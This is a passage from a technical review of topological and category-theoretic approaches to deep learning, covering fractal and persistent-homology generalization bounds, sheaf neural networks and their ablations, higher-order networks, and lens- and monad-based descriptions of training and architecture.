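In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested this dimension and a variant that Dupuis and colleagues had proposed in 2023. The variant ignores the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two settings of the weights. It uses the average difference between their losses on the training examples instead:

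ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) Σ |ℓ(w, zᵢ) − ℓ(w′, zᵢ)|,

where ℓ(w, zᵢ) is the loss on example i. This removes the need for L in the bound.

Tan's group copied the design of Dupuis's experiments, using every combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes. They trained each network until it converged, recorded the next 5,000 steps, and calculated both dimensions. For comparison, they also calculated the norm of the final weights and the learning rate divided by the batch size. The table gives the rank correlations with the generalisation gap, averaged over ten runs of the grid, except for AlexNet, which has only one run.

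| Network and task | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, handwritten digits | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, handwritten digits | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

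The correlations are positive, as the theory predicts, except for the loss-based dimension on AlexNet. But the weight norm correlates more strongly with the generalisation gap in every row. The norm doesn't explain generalisation well either, because its correlation with the gap changes sign between predicting house prices and classifying images. Still, it takes almost no computation, and within any one of these tasks it would rank the networks better.

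The last column suggests a confounder. In the classification tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, both chosen by the experimenter, nearly determines the order of the gaps. The learning rate also sets the size of the steps, which affects the shape of the path, so it could make dimension and gap correlate without any direct link between them.

Tan and colleagues checked this with partial correlations. At each batch size, they removed the part of the dimension and the part of the gap that the learning rate predicts, then correlated what remained. For the five-layer network on digits, with batches of 256, the partial correlation was 0.08 for the Euclidean dimension and 0.10 for the loss-based one. Over all the tests, the learning rate could explain most of the Euclidean correlations. The loss-based dimension did better with the seven-layer network on digits, where its partial correlation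 was positive at all six batch sizes, ranging from 0.30 to 0.82. On house prices it was often strongly negative, reaching −0.82. Tan and colleagues count these negative results among the cases that the learning rate cannot explain, and suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure. However, the theory predicts a positive correlation, so the negative results do not support it.

Partial correlations may be too harsh a test, because runs with the same learning rate and batch size differ only in their random seeds. The dimension estimates are also noisy. For AlexNet, the loss-based dimensions from the first 5,000 steps after convergence had a rank correlation across runs of only 0.14 with those calculated 10,000 steps later. Noise like this would weaken a partial correlation even if the theory were right. A further test, for any statistical dependence at a fixed learning rate,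 found none in 20 of 24 cases on digits but found some in most cases on house prices.

Two other experiments avoid the problem by keeping the learning rate and batch size fixed and changing the generalisation gap in other ways. In one, Tan's group trained networks on random labels until they had memorised those labels, then trained them on the correct ones. Networks that start this way generalise poorly, so their paths should have higher dimensions. This happened with AlexNet, but with a five-layer network on digits and a different image network on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were lower for the networks that generalised worse.

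The other experiment varied the width of an image network. As the network got wider, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a known pattern called double descent, while the gap moved steadily in one direction. Neither dimension tracked the gap, which is what the bound was meant to limit. The Euclidean dimension instead followed the ups and downs of test accuracy, a curious result that may be worth following up.

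These results count most against the scores, because the learning rate cannot explain them. Tan and colleagues suggest that real training may violate the assumptions behind the bounds, or that the dependence between the training path and the data may outweigh the effect of the dimension. They found no pattern in when the scores succeed or fail.

### Better bounds in reply

In *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, Andreeva, Dupuis, Birdal and colleagues (2024) identified a more basic problem. The theory treats training as a continuous path, but a computer takes a finite number of steps, and any finite set of points has dimension 0. The fitted slope therefore didn't measure the quantity in the theorem.

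They therefore dropped the dimension and proved bounds for quantities that make sense for finitely many points. One is E₁, the total length of the bars. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the gap along the recorded path is at most

2B √((2 log E₁ + log(8L√n/B)) / n) + 2B/√n + 3B √((I + log(1/ζ)) / 2n),

where I is the total mutual information, which measures how strongly the path depends on the data. The distance can be either of the two above, among others.

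Another score is positive magnitude, a variant of a measure called magnitude, which can be read as the effective number of distinct points. Two points at distance r have magnitude 2/(1 + e^(−sr)), where s sets the scale. This is close to 1 if they nearly coincide and close to 2 if they are far apart. For larger sets, each point is given a weight and magnitude is the sum of the weights. Positive magnitude adds up only the positive weights.

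Andreeva and colleagues tested the new scores on image transformers (ViT and Swin) and graph neural networks (GraphSage and GatedGCN), again with six learning rates and six batch sizes. The table shows the scores' rank correlations with the gap, all using the loss-based distance. Each value is the average of two correlations, one calculated while only the learning rate varies and the other while only the batch size varies.

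| Network and dataset | Persistent homology dimension | Total bar length E₁ | Positive magnitude (s = √n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GraphSage, digits | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GatedGCN, digits | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

They present these results as a refutation of Tan's group, whose experiments they consider too limited. The new scores are clearly better, but the results in the first column support the criticism of the original dimension, which did badly on the larger, more modern networks that the debate had not yet covered.

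The table also doesn't show whether the learning rate is a confounder, because the learning rate can affect both the score and the generalisation gap even when nothing else varies. The main comparison tests the new scores only against persistent homology dimension and magnitude, not against the weight norm. E₁ is large when the recorded positions are spread out, so an obvious ablation would be to replace it with the average distance between them. If that distance predicted the gap equally well, the bars would be unnecessary.

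Theorists have since concentrated on the mutual information term, which Andreeva and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) extended the topological bounds to diffusion models, a type of generative model, but the term remained. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that all the earlier fractal and topological bounds contain such a term.

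*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux et al., 2025) replaces the total mutual information term with a stability assumption. Replacing a few training examples must change the losses along the training path by no more than a fixed amount per example. This is progress, because stability is a more familiar property than total mutual information, which can be infinite. The stability constant also multiplies the topological quantity in the new bounds, which gives that quantity more influence. Someone still has to show that a given training method is stable enough for the guarantee to be useful, and a tighter theorem would not by itself explain the results of the experiments with bad starts and wider networks.

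### Both scores come from spanning trees

Neural persistence and persistent homology dimension use only the part of persistent homology that tracks how separate pieces merge, and leave out loops and hollows. In the layer with a block of strong weights, the fourth strong edge closed a loop, but this did not affect the score. Similarly, for the four corners of a square, three sides give bars of length 1, so E₁ is 3, and the loop that the fourth side closes adds nothing.

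A spanning tree contains all the information in this part of the barcode. Kruskal's algorithm, the textbook method for finding one, sorts the edges and keeps each edge that joins two separate pieces. For the path of training, the edges of the shortest possible tree, called the minimum spanning tree, have the same lengths as the bars. Rieck and colleagues acknowledged the equivalence for neural persistence and added that a form of hierarchical clustering would give the same information. They left out loops because connected pieces are easier to interpret and much faster to compute, and because earlier research suggested that connected pieces capture a lot. Birdal and colleagues called the restriction to connected pieces the main limitation of their study. Leroux and colleagues define the persistent homology dimension with a minimum spanning tree.

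The theory doesn't need homology either, because the bound follows from two earlier results. Kozma, Lotker and Stupp proved in 2006 that the dimension computed from spanning trees equals the upper box-counting dimension, an older measure based on how many small balls it takes to cover a set. In 2020, Şimşekli and colleagues related the generalisation gap to box-counting dimension.

The word "topological" therefore adds little in both cases. The work could be rewritten in terms of spanning trees without losing any score, algorithm or bound, although connectedness is a topological property and topological data analysis supplied the software and probably the idea. Because these scores do not detect loops or hollows, their failures are not evidence that such features are useless for predicting generalisation. Testing that would require a score that changes when a loop appears, and a comparison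 with the weight norm and the learning rate from the start.

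## Sheaves and higher-order structure in graph networks

Neural persistence and persistent homology dimension measure already trained networks. Sheaf researchers mostly build new networks, so an ablation can test their claims directly.

### Two complaints about averaging

A graph network starts with a list of numbers, its features, for every node. In a graph of linked web pages, the features might record which words each page contains, and the task might be to tell students' pages from course pages. In a very common design, Thomas Kipf and Max Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), each layer computes

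X_new = σ((I − Δ) X W).

Each row of X holds one node's features, W is a table of learned weights and σ is an activation function. Δ is the normalised graph Laplacian, which measures how much each node differs from its neighbours. Multiplying X by I − Δ replaces each node's features with roughly the average of its neighbours' features (most implementations also include the node's own).

*Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (Bodnar, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2022) points out that without W and σ this is a step of heat diffusion. Heat evens out, so all the nodes in a connected graph approach the same value, apart from a factor that depends on how many neighbours each one has. Stacked layers may therefore make the nodes too alike to classify, which is the first complaint, oversmoothing.

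The second complaint concerns heterophily, where edges tend to join nodes of different classes, so averaging over neighbours mixes the classes. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of fraudsters, who often deal with honest customers, and dating networks, where most links join people of opposite genders. *On the Sheafification of Higher-Order Message Passing* (2025) relates the two complaints with an example. If two classes form two disconnected groups, diffusion gives each group its own value, which is ideal for a classifier, but adding a few edges between the groups makes both eventually reach the same value.

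### Letting neighbours differ

A sheaf on a graph assigns a vector space to every node and every edge. It also assigns a restriction map to each end of each edge, which is a matrix that carries the node's vector into the edge's space. Bodnar and colleagues borrow an interpretation from Hansen and Ghrist, in which a node's vector is its private opinion and the restriction map determines how it expresses that opinion to a particular neighbour. Two neighbours agree if their public statements match, even if their private opinions differ. The total disagreement is

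E(x) = Σ ‖F_u x_u − F_v x_v‖²,

where the sum runs over the edges, and F_u and F_v are the restriction maps at the two ends of an edge. The sheaf Laplacian is the matrix that gives each node its share of the disagreement:

(L x)_v = Σ F_vᵀ (F_v x_v − F_u x_u),

summed over the neighbours u of v. If every node has a single number and every map is 1, this is the ordinary graph Laplacian.

Suppose two linked nodes have the values 1 and −1. With the trivial sheaf, their disagreement is (1 − (−1))² = 4. The Laplacian gives 2 at the first node and −2 at the second, so a diffusion step that subtracts half of this leaves both nodes at 0 and makes them indistinguishable. If the second node's restriction map flips the sign instead, both nodes map to 1 on the edge, the disagreement is 0, and diffusion leaves the values unchanged at 1 and −1.

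### From hand-made signs to learned maps

Hansen and Gebhart tested this idea on artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes whose edges had positive or negative weights. They built the sheaf by hand, flipping a sign on each negative edge. Their sheaf networks nearly always beat GCNs, which did only slightly better than chance. But the GCNs did not use the signs, so the experiment mainly shows that the signs were useful. Hansen and Gebhart acknowledged that many popular datasets have no obvious sheaf, and suggested learning one from the data.

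Bodnar and colleagues did this two years later. In their networks, a small learned function takes the features of two linked nodes and produces the restriction maps for the edge between them, with a new sheaf at every layer. Leaving out a second table of weights, which mixes the numbers within each node's vector, a layer computes

X_new = X − σ(Δ_F X W),

where Δ_F is the normalised sheaf Laplacian. Each node keeps its old features and subtracts a correction, an arrangement known as a residual connection.

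The theory behind the design concerns pure diffusion, without weights or activation function. As time goes on, diffusion removes everything except the part of the features on which all neighbours agree. Whether it can separate the classes therefore depends on the available sheaves, and Bodnar and colleagues proved several results about this:

- If each node has one number and both ends of every edge have the same map, which covers ordinary graphs with positive weights, diffusion cannot separate two equally large classes when every edge joins one class to the other.
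- If the two maps on an edge may have opposite signs, some sheaf separates the two classes in any connected graph.
- With one number per node, no sheaf of this kind can separate three or more classes, however many feature channels the network has.
- With d numbers per node, diagonal maps can separate up to d classes. Orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections) can separate up to 2d, at least when d is 2 or 4.

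They concluded that any node classification task reduces to "performing diffusion with the right sheaf". This is true but of limited help, because in the proof for two classes the right sheaf flips the sign on exactly those edges that join different classes, and knowing which edges those are nearly solves the task. They also proved that a large enough function can represent any sheaf if no two edges have the same pair of endpoint features, but this does not guarantee that training will find the right one. Training did find it in their artificial test, where every edge joined different classes and the network learned to flip the sign on all of them.

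On real data, the best sheaf network came first on five of six heterophilous datasets and second on the other. On three datasets where neighbours are usually alike, it was within about one percentage point of the top model. These results led to many follow-up designs, most of them tested on the same datasets.

### Fixing every map to the identity

*On the Necessity of Learnable Sheaf Laplacians*, published in March 2026 by Hernandez Caralt, Gonzalez i Catala and colleagues, tested the general design with every restriction map fixed to the identity. Pietro Liò was an author of both this paper and the 2022 paper. The table compares the accuracies from this ablation, in per cent, with those that Bodnar's group reported for three other methods. The network without a graph uses only each node's own features.

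| Dataset | Nodes | GCN | Network without a graph | Best sheaf network (2022) | Identity maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 183 | 55.1 | 80.8 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 51.8 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| Cornell | 183 | 60.5 | 81.9 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 53.4 | 28.8 | 56.3 | 53.3 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 64.8 | 46.2 | 68.7 | 67.4 |

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also compared the identity network with seven later families of sheaf networks. Across all 36 comparisons, the learned sheaf performed better by more than a standard deviation only once, in the 2022 result on Squirrel, while the identity network did so five times.

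A network with a trivial sheaf beats a GCN by 33 points on Texas. The network without a graph also beats the GCN, by 21 to 34 points on the first three datasets, so the GCN's main problem is probably that it blurs each node's own features. A residual connection is enough to avoid this, which may explain the trivial sheaf's result.

Another reason, according to Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, is that heterophily need not be harmful. If everyone in a dating network is linked to people of the opposite gender, the average of a person's neighbours reveals that person's gender. The harm depends on whether different classes have different kinds of neighbours, and by a measure from Wang and colleagues, all five datasets have this "good" heterophily. That result depends on the cut-off. Hernandez Caralt's group used 0.2, the value Wang's group used in practice. With the theoretical value of 1, all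 five datasets would count as mixed.

They then tested the diffusion theory itself, using the Rayleigh quotient, which is the disagreement divided by the squared size of the features:

R(x) = xᵀΔx / xᵀx.

For the two nodes with values 1 and −1, the quotient is 4/2 = 2 with the trivial sheaf and 0 with the sign flip. In trained sheaf networks, it was generally higher when measured with the learned sheaf than with the trivial one. If these networks behaved like diffusion, it would be expected to fall towards 0 with the learned sheaf and stay higher with the trivial one. The identity networks did not appear to oversmooth more than the sheaf networks.

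This means that the limit of infinitely many layers can't explain why these networks work, but it doesn't refute any theorem. The theory concerns that limit, while the trained networks had five layers or fewer. Bodnar and colleagues had also proved that the weights in a full sheaf network can increase disagreement.

The ablation has clear limits. It comes from a short workshop paper and uses small datasets, and accuracy on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell varies by about four or five points depending on how the data is split. The rival networks' scores come from earlier papers rather than new runs. On Wisconsin, Squirrel and Chameleon, the identity network also includes a fixed extra entry of 1 or −1 in the products of restriction maps, so it is not purely an identity sheaf there, although it still learns no maps.

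### Better datasets and more controls

The datasets are a bigger problem. Platonov and colleagues found that more than half the nodes in Squirrel and Chameleon are duplicates. The nodes are Wikipedia articles, and the classes are levels of traffic. In Squirrel, 48 nodes have the same 15 neighbours and the same monthly traffic. Copies of one article appear in both the training and the test data, so a network can label test articles correctly by memorising their training copies. When Platonov's group removed the duplicates, the best of 17 models on Squirrel fell to tenth place. The one clear win for learned maps in the ablation was on Squirrel, so it may be partly due to this leak. In Texas, another of the datasets, one class has only one member.

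Platonov and colleagues collected five new heterophilous datasets, on which standard graph networks almost always beat the specialised ones. They found it consistently useful to process a node's own features separately from its neighbours'. *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) adds that researchers often fail to tune their models properly and test too little on the datasets where heterophily really is hard.

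Liu (2026), in *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?*, repeated the identity test on the new datasets with much better controls. Liu retrained a recent eight-layer design, Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion, from scratch with each of seven alternatives to the full learned maps, tuning the learning rate for each. The table shows three of these alternatives. In the last column, the network still learns a map for every edge but assigns the maps to edges at random on every pass. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show AUROC, the chance that the network ranks a random member of the target class above a random non-member. All values are percentages.

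| Dataset | Learned maps | Identity maps | One learned pair per layer | Learned maps, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 84.5 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 47.8 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Questions | 77.2 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 77.5 |
| Tolokers | 84.6 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| Minesweeper | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 92.6 |

Identity maps are clearly worse on the first three datasets, so the March ablation's result does not hold everywhere. But on Amazon-Ratings and Questions, assigning maps to edges at random works about as well as the full sheaf. The network benefits from having many different maps, and it hardly matters which edge gets which map. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each map captures the relationship between two particular nodes.

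Roman-Empire is the exception. Its nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, its edges follow word order and grammar, and its classes are grammatical roles. The full learned maps beat the best of the seven alternatives by 2.9 points. This is the best evidence so far that a learned sheaf can be useful, on a graph where the relationship between neighbours obviously matters.

Even this result depends on the design. With the original 2022 network at its usual learning rate, identity maps plus extra layers for each node beat general learned maps on all ten splits of Roman-Empire, with a median of 80.3% against 75.8%. *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) notes that the released version of Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion adds the neighbours' transformed features instead of subtracting disagreements. The network's success therefore supports edge-specific maps more than the diffusion theory,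 though Liu found a similar advantage over random assignment in a version that does use disagreements.

Liu also showed that altering the maps in a trained network is a misleading test of whether they are needed, because the network can rely heavily on maps it could have done without. Shuffling the maps among the edges lowered the score of all 50 trained networks. On Minesweeper, replacing a trained network's maps with identity maps cut its AUROC by 37 points, yet a network trained with identity maps from the start did better than the original.

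Most of these tests involve a single fixed graph. In *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026) tested sheaf networks on 14 datasets that require handling new graphs or new parts of graphs, such as unfamiliar molecules. They used 1,890 short training runs to pick the most promising designs, then trained those in full. The sheaf networks did not match the strongest published model on any dataset. They came within 1.4% on average on the four closest datasets but were about 30% behind on the four worst. On ZINC, a molecular dataset, the best sheaf network had an error of 0.088, against 0.065 for a plain graph network with the same modern components and 0.057 for the best model of any kind.

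Those components, which include residual connections and dropout, accounted for 26.7% of the variation in scores, and the choices about the sheaf together accounted for 21.1%. Giving each node a longer vector helped on 13 datasets, but the benefit was no greater on those where information has to travel far, so it probably came just from making the networks larger. The comparison may be slightly unfair to sheaves, because Fiorini and colleagues adopted a training procedure developed for other networks, and on one dataset its standard normalisation step ruined the sheaf networks' results. They also didn't try identity maps. Such comparisons should become easier with *Sheaf-MPNN*, whose software puts fifteen families of sheaf networks into one framework.

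### A theoretical reply

*Demystifying Oversmoothing in Sheaf Neural Networks* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defends the diffusion theory by refining it. Earlier work judged a sheaf by the dimension of its space of perfect agreement. This can mislead, because an identity sheaf with eight numbers per node has an eight-dimensional space of perfect agreement in which every node has the same value. Dong and colleagues instead consider how a vector changes when the restriction maps carry it around a loop in the graph. Identity maps always return the vector unchanged, whereas their theorem requires that some vectors change and that enough others do not.

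In untrained networks with up to 128 layers, the results fitted the theory well. Differences between neighbouring nodes shrank by six to eight orders of magnitude in ordinary graph networks and in sheaf networks with identity maps, and much more slowly in those with general maps. After training on Cora, a citation network, identity maps did about as well as general ones. All the sheaf networks stayed at about 80% accuracy, while ordinary graph networks lost accuracy beyond eight layers.

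Dong and colleagues reply that training masks the effect and that their theorem concerns what a sheaf can do at infinite depth. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but people use trained networks, in which the identity maps performed just as well. *A Bochner Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians* (2026) states more directly that existing theory covers what diffusion converges to and which sheaves a network can represent, but not which sheaves training finds.

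### Triangles, cells and hyperedges

Sheaves add structure to the edges of a graph, while another branch of topological deep learning replaces the graph with a more general structure. A hypergraph has edges that can join any number of nodes, such as all the people who co-wrote a paper. A simplicial complex includes filled triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and a cell complex can also include other shapes, such as the ring of atoms in a benzene molecule. Networks on these structures can pass messages between edges and faces as well as nodes. *Architectures of Topological Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, argues that graphs are too limited because social interactions can involve more than two people and electrostatic interactions more than two atoms. It reports that the new networks have achieved state-of-the-art results on many tasks.

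Papamarkou, Birdal and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper*, are more cautious. They argue that topological deep learning can complement graph networks, and their best examples are wins in a series of drug-design competitions and forecasts of new coronavirus variants about two months in advance. These results are impressive, but they credit the competition wins to persistent homology, which supplies features to a model, so the wins are little evidence about message passing on complexes. Their first open problem is to find compelling applications where topology gives "a competitive edge". They also list scarce suitable data, missing benchmarks, limited software, no framework for weighing benefits against drawbacks, and poor scalability.

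The *ICML 2023 Topological Deep Learning Challenge* (2023) attributed the field's limited adoption to fragmented software and a lack of benchmarks, and asked entrants to contribute code to a shared library. *TopoBench* (Telyatnikov, Bernardez and colleagues, 2024) then provided a common framework for benchmarking. But most of its datasets are ordinary graphs converted procedurally into complexes, an objection raised in *No Triangulation Without Representation* (Schmidt, Carrasco and colleagues, 2026).

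Schmidt's group, which includes Rieck, tested networks on data that really are higher-dimensional. They extended MANTRA, a collection of surfaces and three-dimensional spaces built from triangles or tetrahedra, in which a network has to identify the shape. Plain graph networks reached almost perfect scores and the higher-order ones lagged behind, even though the task ought to favour topological networks. The graph networks did need a suitable representation, such as a graph with a node for every vertex, edge and triangle, which contains all the information in the triangulation. Poor software may also have lowered the scores of some higher-order networks, since several published versions needed substantial changes before they would work.

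The second, harder test was whether the networks could generalise to finer triangulations. Splitting a triangle into smaller ones does not change the surface, so a network that has learned topology should give the same answer. Every network failed, even after seeing similar changes in training. The Euler characteristic, which is the number of vertices minus edges plus triangles, stays the same when triangles are split. For a tetrahedron it is 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, and adding a vertex in the middle of one face and joining it to the three corners gives 5 − 9 + 6 = 2. This number, together with whether the surface is orientable, identifies any closed surface. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that current networks learn accidental features of the triangulation instead of the topology.

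### Building models and explaining them

Sheaf networks and higher-order networks are tools for building models, and none of these researchers has used a sheaf or a complex to explain how a particular existing network makes its predictions. Bodnar and colleagues come closest with their account of GCNs, which traces both oversmoothing and the trouble with heterophily to the trivial sheaf. It also suggests why earlier designers had found negative edge weights helpful. The account is correct and compact as a description of diffusion, but when Dong and colleagues trained deeper and deeper GCNs on Cora, accuracy fell while the measured differences between neighbours did not shrink much, so something other than oversmoothing seems to have caused the drop.

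Some advocates also consider sheaf networks easier to understand than other networks. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes them as "a significant leap forward" and as interpretable. Liu gives a reason for doubt. If a network processes its messages with a single linear formula, only d of the d² numbers in a map affect the result. With d = 8, the other 56 dimensions can vary without changing any prediction. Nonlinear networks usually constrain the maps more, but class labels alone still don't determine them. On Roman-Empire, the grammatical roles of the two connected words explained about half the variation in the learned maps, so the maps did partly show what that network had learned.

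## Category theory as a language for training and architecture

Category theorists, unlike sheaf researchers, have mostly offered new descriptions of how people build and train networks. The value of these descriptions therefore depends largely on whether they lead to something testable, such as a method or a prediction.

### Functors, lenses and the chain rule

Arrows in a category compose, and composing a chain of them gives the same result however they are grouped. Each object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Sets and the functions between them form a category. So do spaces of fixed-length lists of numbers and the smooth functions between them, which include many neural networks.

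A functor translates one category into another and preserves composition. If g ∘ f means "first f, then g", a functor F has to satisfy

F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f).

Taking derivatives is not a functor, because composing the derivatives of two functions doesn't generally give the derivative of their composite. Let f(x) = 3x and g(y) = y², so that applying f and then g gives 9x², whose derivative is 18x. The separate derivatives are 3 and 2y, and feeding the first into the second gives 6. The results differ because the derivative of g depends on the value that reaches g, and the derivative of f doesn't include that value.

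A lens fixes this by pairing a forward map with a backward map. The forward map f takes an input to an output. The backward map f* takes the original input together with a message about the output, and returns a message about the input. For derivatives, f*(x, v) = f′(x) · v. Two lenses compose as follows:

forward: x ↦ g(f(x))

backward: (x, v) ↦ f*(x, g*(f(x), v)).

Take x = 2. Going forward, f gives 6 and g gives 36. Going backward, we start with the message 1. The backward map of g uses the stored value 6 and returns 2 × 6 × 1 = 12, and that of f returns 3 × 12 = 36. This is correct, since 18x is 36 at x = 2. (The two answers agree only by coincidence. At x = 3 they are 81 forward and 54 backward.)

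The map that sends each smooth function to its lens is a functor, which restates the chain rule from calculus. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradient, applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. Automatic differentiation software such as PyTorch and JAX does the same for almost any program made of differentiable steps. Engineers were using this calculation before anyone described it with lenses.

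### Learners that ask for different inputs

In *Backprop as Functor*, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) asked how to join two learning algorithms into one. Suppose one algorithm learns a function from A to B and another learns a function from B to C. The training examples for the combined task are pairs from A and C, so the first algorithm has no correct answers in B to learn from.

Their solution is to have the second algorithm supply them. A learner, as they define it, has four parts:

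- a set of possible parameters
- an implementation function, which calculates the output from the parameters and the input
- an update function, which returns new parameters after seeing an example
- a request function, which returns the input that the learner would have preferred.

For example, suppose the first learner multiplies its input by p = 1 and the second multiplies by q = 3. The input is 2, the correct final answer is 5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error. The first learner outputs 2 and the second outputs 6, which is too high by 1. The second learner changes q to 3 − 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 2.8 and sends back the request 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. The first learner uses −1 as its correct answer. Its output was too high by 3, so it changes p to 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.4. Ordinary gradient descent on the whole calculation also gives p = 0.4 and q = 2.8.

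The main theorem is that, for a suitable loss, gradient descent gives a functor from differentiable functions with parameters to learners. This means that turning two functions into learners and then joining them gives the same result as joining the functions first and then turning the combined function into a learner.

Fong and colleagues interpret the request as a corrected input that would have reduced the error. In this example it would have increased the error, since 3 × −1 = −3 is further from 5 than 6 is. It seems better to think of the request as an encoded gradient, chosen so that the first learner's usual update rule gives the correct result. This encoding works only if a certain derivative of the loss is invertible, so that we can convert a gradient back into a target. Cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, doesn't quite satisfy this condition, although Fong and colleagues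 show that requests still make sense for the values that occur in practice.

They write that the proof "amounts to observing that the chain rule is functorial". Their contribution is mainly generality. The theorem covers every differentiable function with parameters, so engineers can divide a network into any parts they like, not just layers. Learners also don't have to use derivatives. Someone could attach a component with a completely different update rule, as long as it can make requests, though the theory doesn't guarantee that the combination will learn well.

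The theorem also contained a small error, which *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) corrected. Fong and colleagues had treated different parametrisations of the same function as equivalent, but a step of gradient descent can turn them into different functions. For example, a learner can multiply its input by p, with p = 1, or by s/2, with s = 2. If the input is 2 and the correct answer is 4, one step raises the multiplier to 1.4 in the first case and to 1.1 in the second. Amari's natural gradient was designed to remove this dependence on parametrisation.

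### Optimisers and Boolean circuits

Cruttwell and colleagues rebuilt the theory from three ingredients: a construction that adds parameters to the arrows of a category, another that turns arrows into lenses, and seven axioms that an operation must satisfy to count as a reverse derivative. Combining them gives parametric lenses, which pass information both ways between inputs, outputs and parameters.

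In this version the loss, the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule for changing the weights) are all separate lenses. Separating the loss removes the condition that excluded cross-entropy. This version also makes some differences between optimisers easy to see. Plain gradient descent passes the current weights p forward unchanged and adds the correction on the way back. Nesterov momentum stores a previous change s and passes p + γs forward, where γ is a fixed number, so the network calculates its gradient slightly ahead of its current weights. Attaching the optimiser to the input instead of the weights gives "deep dreaming", in which the computer alters an image, such as a landscape photograph, to raise the score a trained classifier gives it for a class such as "cat".

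The same construction works for Boolean circuits, where every value is 0 or 1 and addition means "exclusive or" (so 1 + 1 = 0). For example, suppose a circuit multiplies a parameter p by an input a. If p = 0, a = 1 and the correct output is 1, the circuit outputs 0 and the error is 0 + 1 = 1. The backward map multiplies this error by a, which gives a correction of 1. The new parameter is 0 + 1 = 1, so the circuit now gives the correct output. Wilson and Zanasi had trained Boolean circuits this way in 2020, and the general theory covers both their method and ordinary gradient descent.

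Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a small Python library. They used it to build a classifier for handwritten digits, which was about as accurate as the same model in Keras, a mainstream package. This is good evidence that the library is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone should switch to it. The researchers find it simpler because composing lenses gives the gradient automatically, and users can define a new optimiser by writing one new lens. However, mainstream packages also compute gradients automatically and support custom optimisers.

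A later version, *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024), keeps the same basic ingredients. Cruttwell and colleagues also suggested replacing lenses with optics, a more general kind of two-way map, to handle programs that branch.

Removing the category theory would therefore not change the gradients of ordinary networks. The Boolean circuits are a better argument for using it, because the axioms specify what a substitute for the derivative has to do, and researchers can then look for one where calculus doesn't apply. How useful this is depends on whether such circuits learn better than circuits trained in other ways, which can't be determined from the axioms.

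### Equivariance and beyond

The 2024 position paper by Gavranović and colleagues, *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, is about the design of networks rather than their training. It starts from equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way:

f(g · x) = g · f(x),

where g is a transformation such as shifting a picture. Equivariance can determine much of a layer's design. Suppose a linear layer takes a picture with two pixels to another picture with two pixels. It has four weights:

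out₁ = a · in₁ + b · in₂ and out₂ = c · in₁ + d · in₂.

If swapping the input pixels must always swap the output pixels, then a = d and b = c, so only two different weights remain. The same argument applied to shifts of larger pictures gives convolutional layers, which use the same small set of weights everywhere in the picture.

Gavranović and colleagues recover equivariance with monads. A monad is, roughly, a functor from a category to itself that adds some structure, with rules for adding trivial structure and for merging two layers of structure into one. For shifts, the monad sends the set of pictures to the set of pairs of a shift and a picture. The trivial structure is a shift by zero, and two shifts merge into their sum. An algebra for this monad takes each pair and returns the shifted picture. A homomorphism between two such algebras is a function that gives the same result whether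 the shift happens before or after it, which is what it means for a function to be equivariant.

*Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the step from geometric to categorical deep learning as replacing equivariant maps with these homomorphisms. This matters because every transformation in a group has an inverse, but many computations do not. For example, a shortest-route program may compare routes of length 3 and 5 and keep only the 3. No group can represent this step because the 5 can't be recovered from the result.

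Without the monad's two rules, the same idea covers the processing of lists. A fold is a function on lists that satisfies

f(empty list) = r₀ and f(first item, rest) = r₁(first item, f(rest)).

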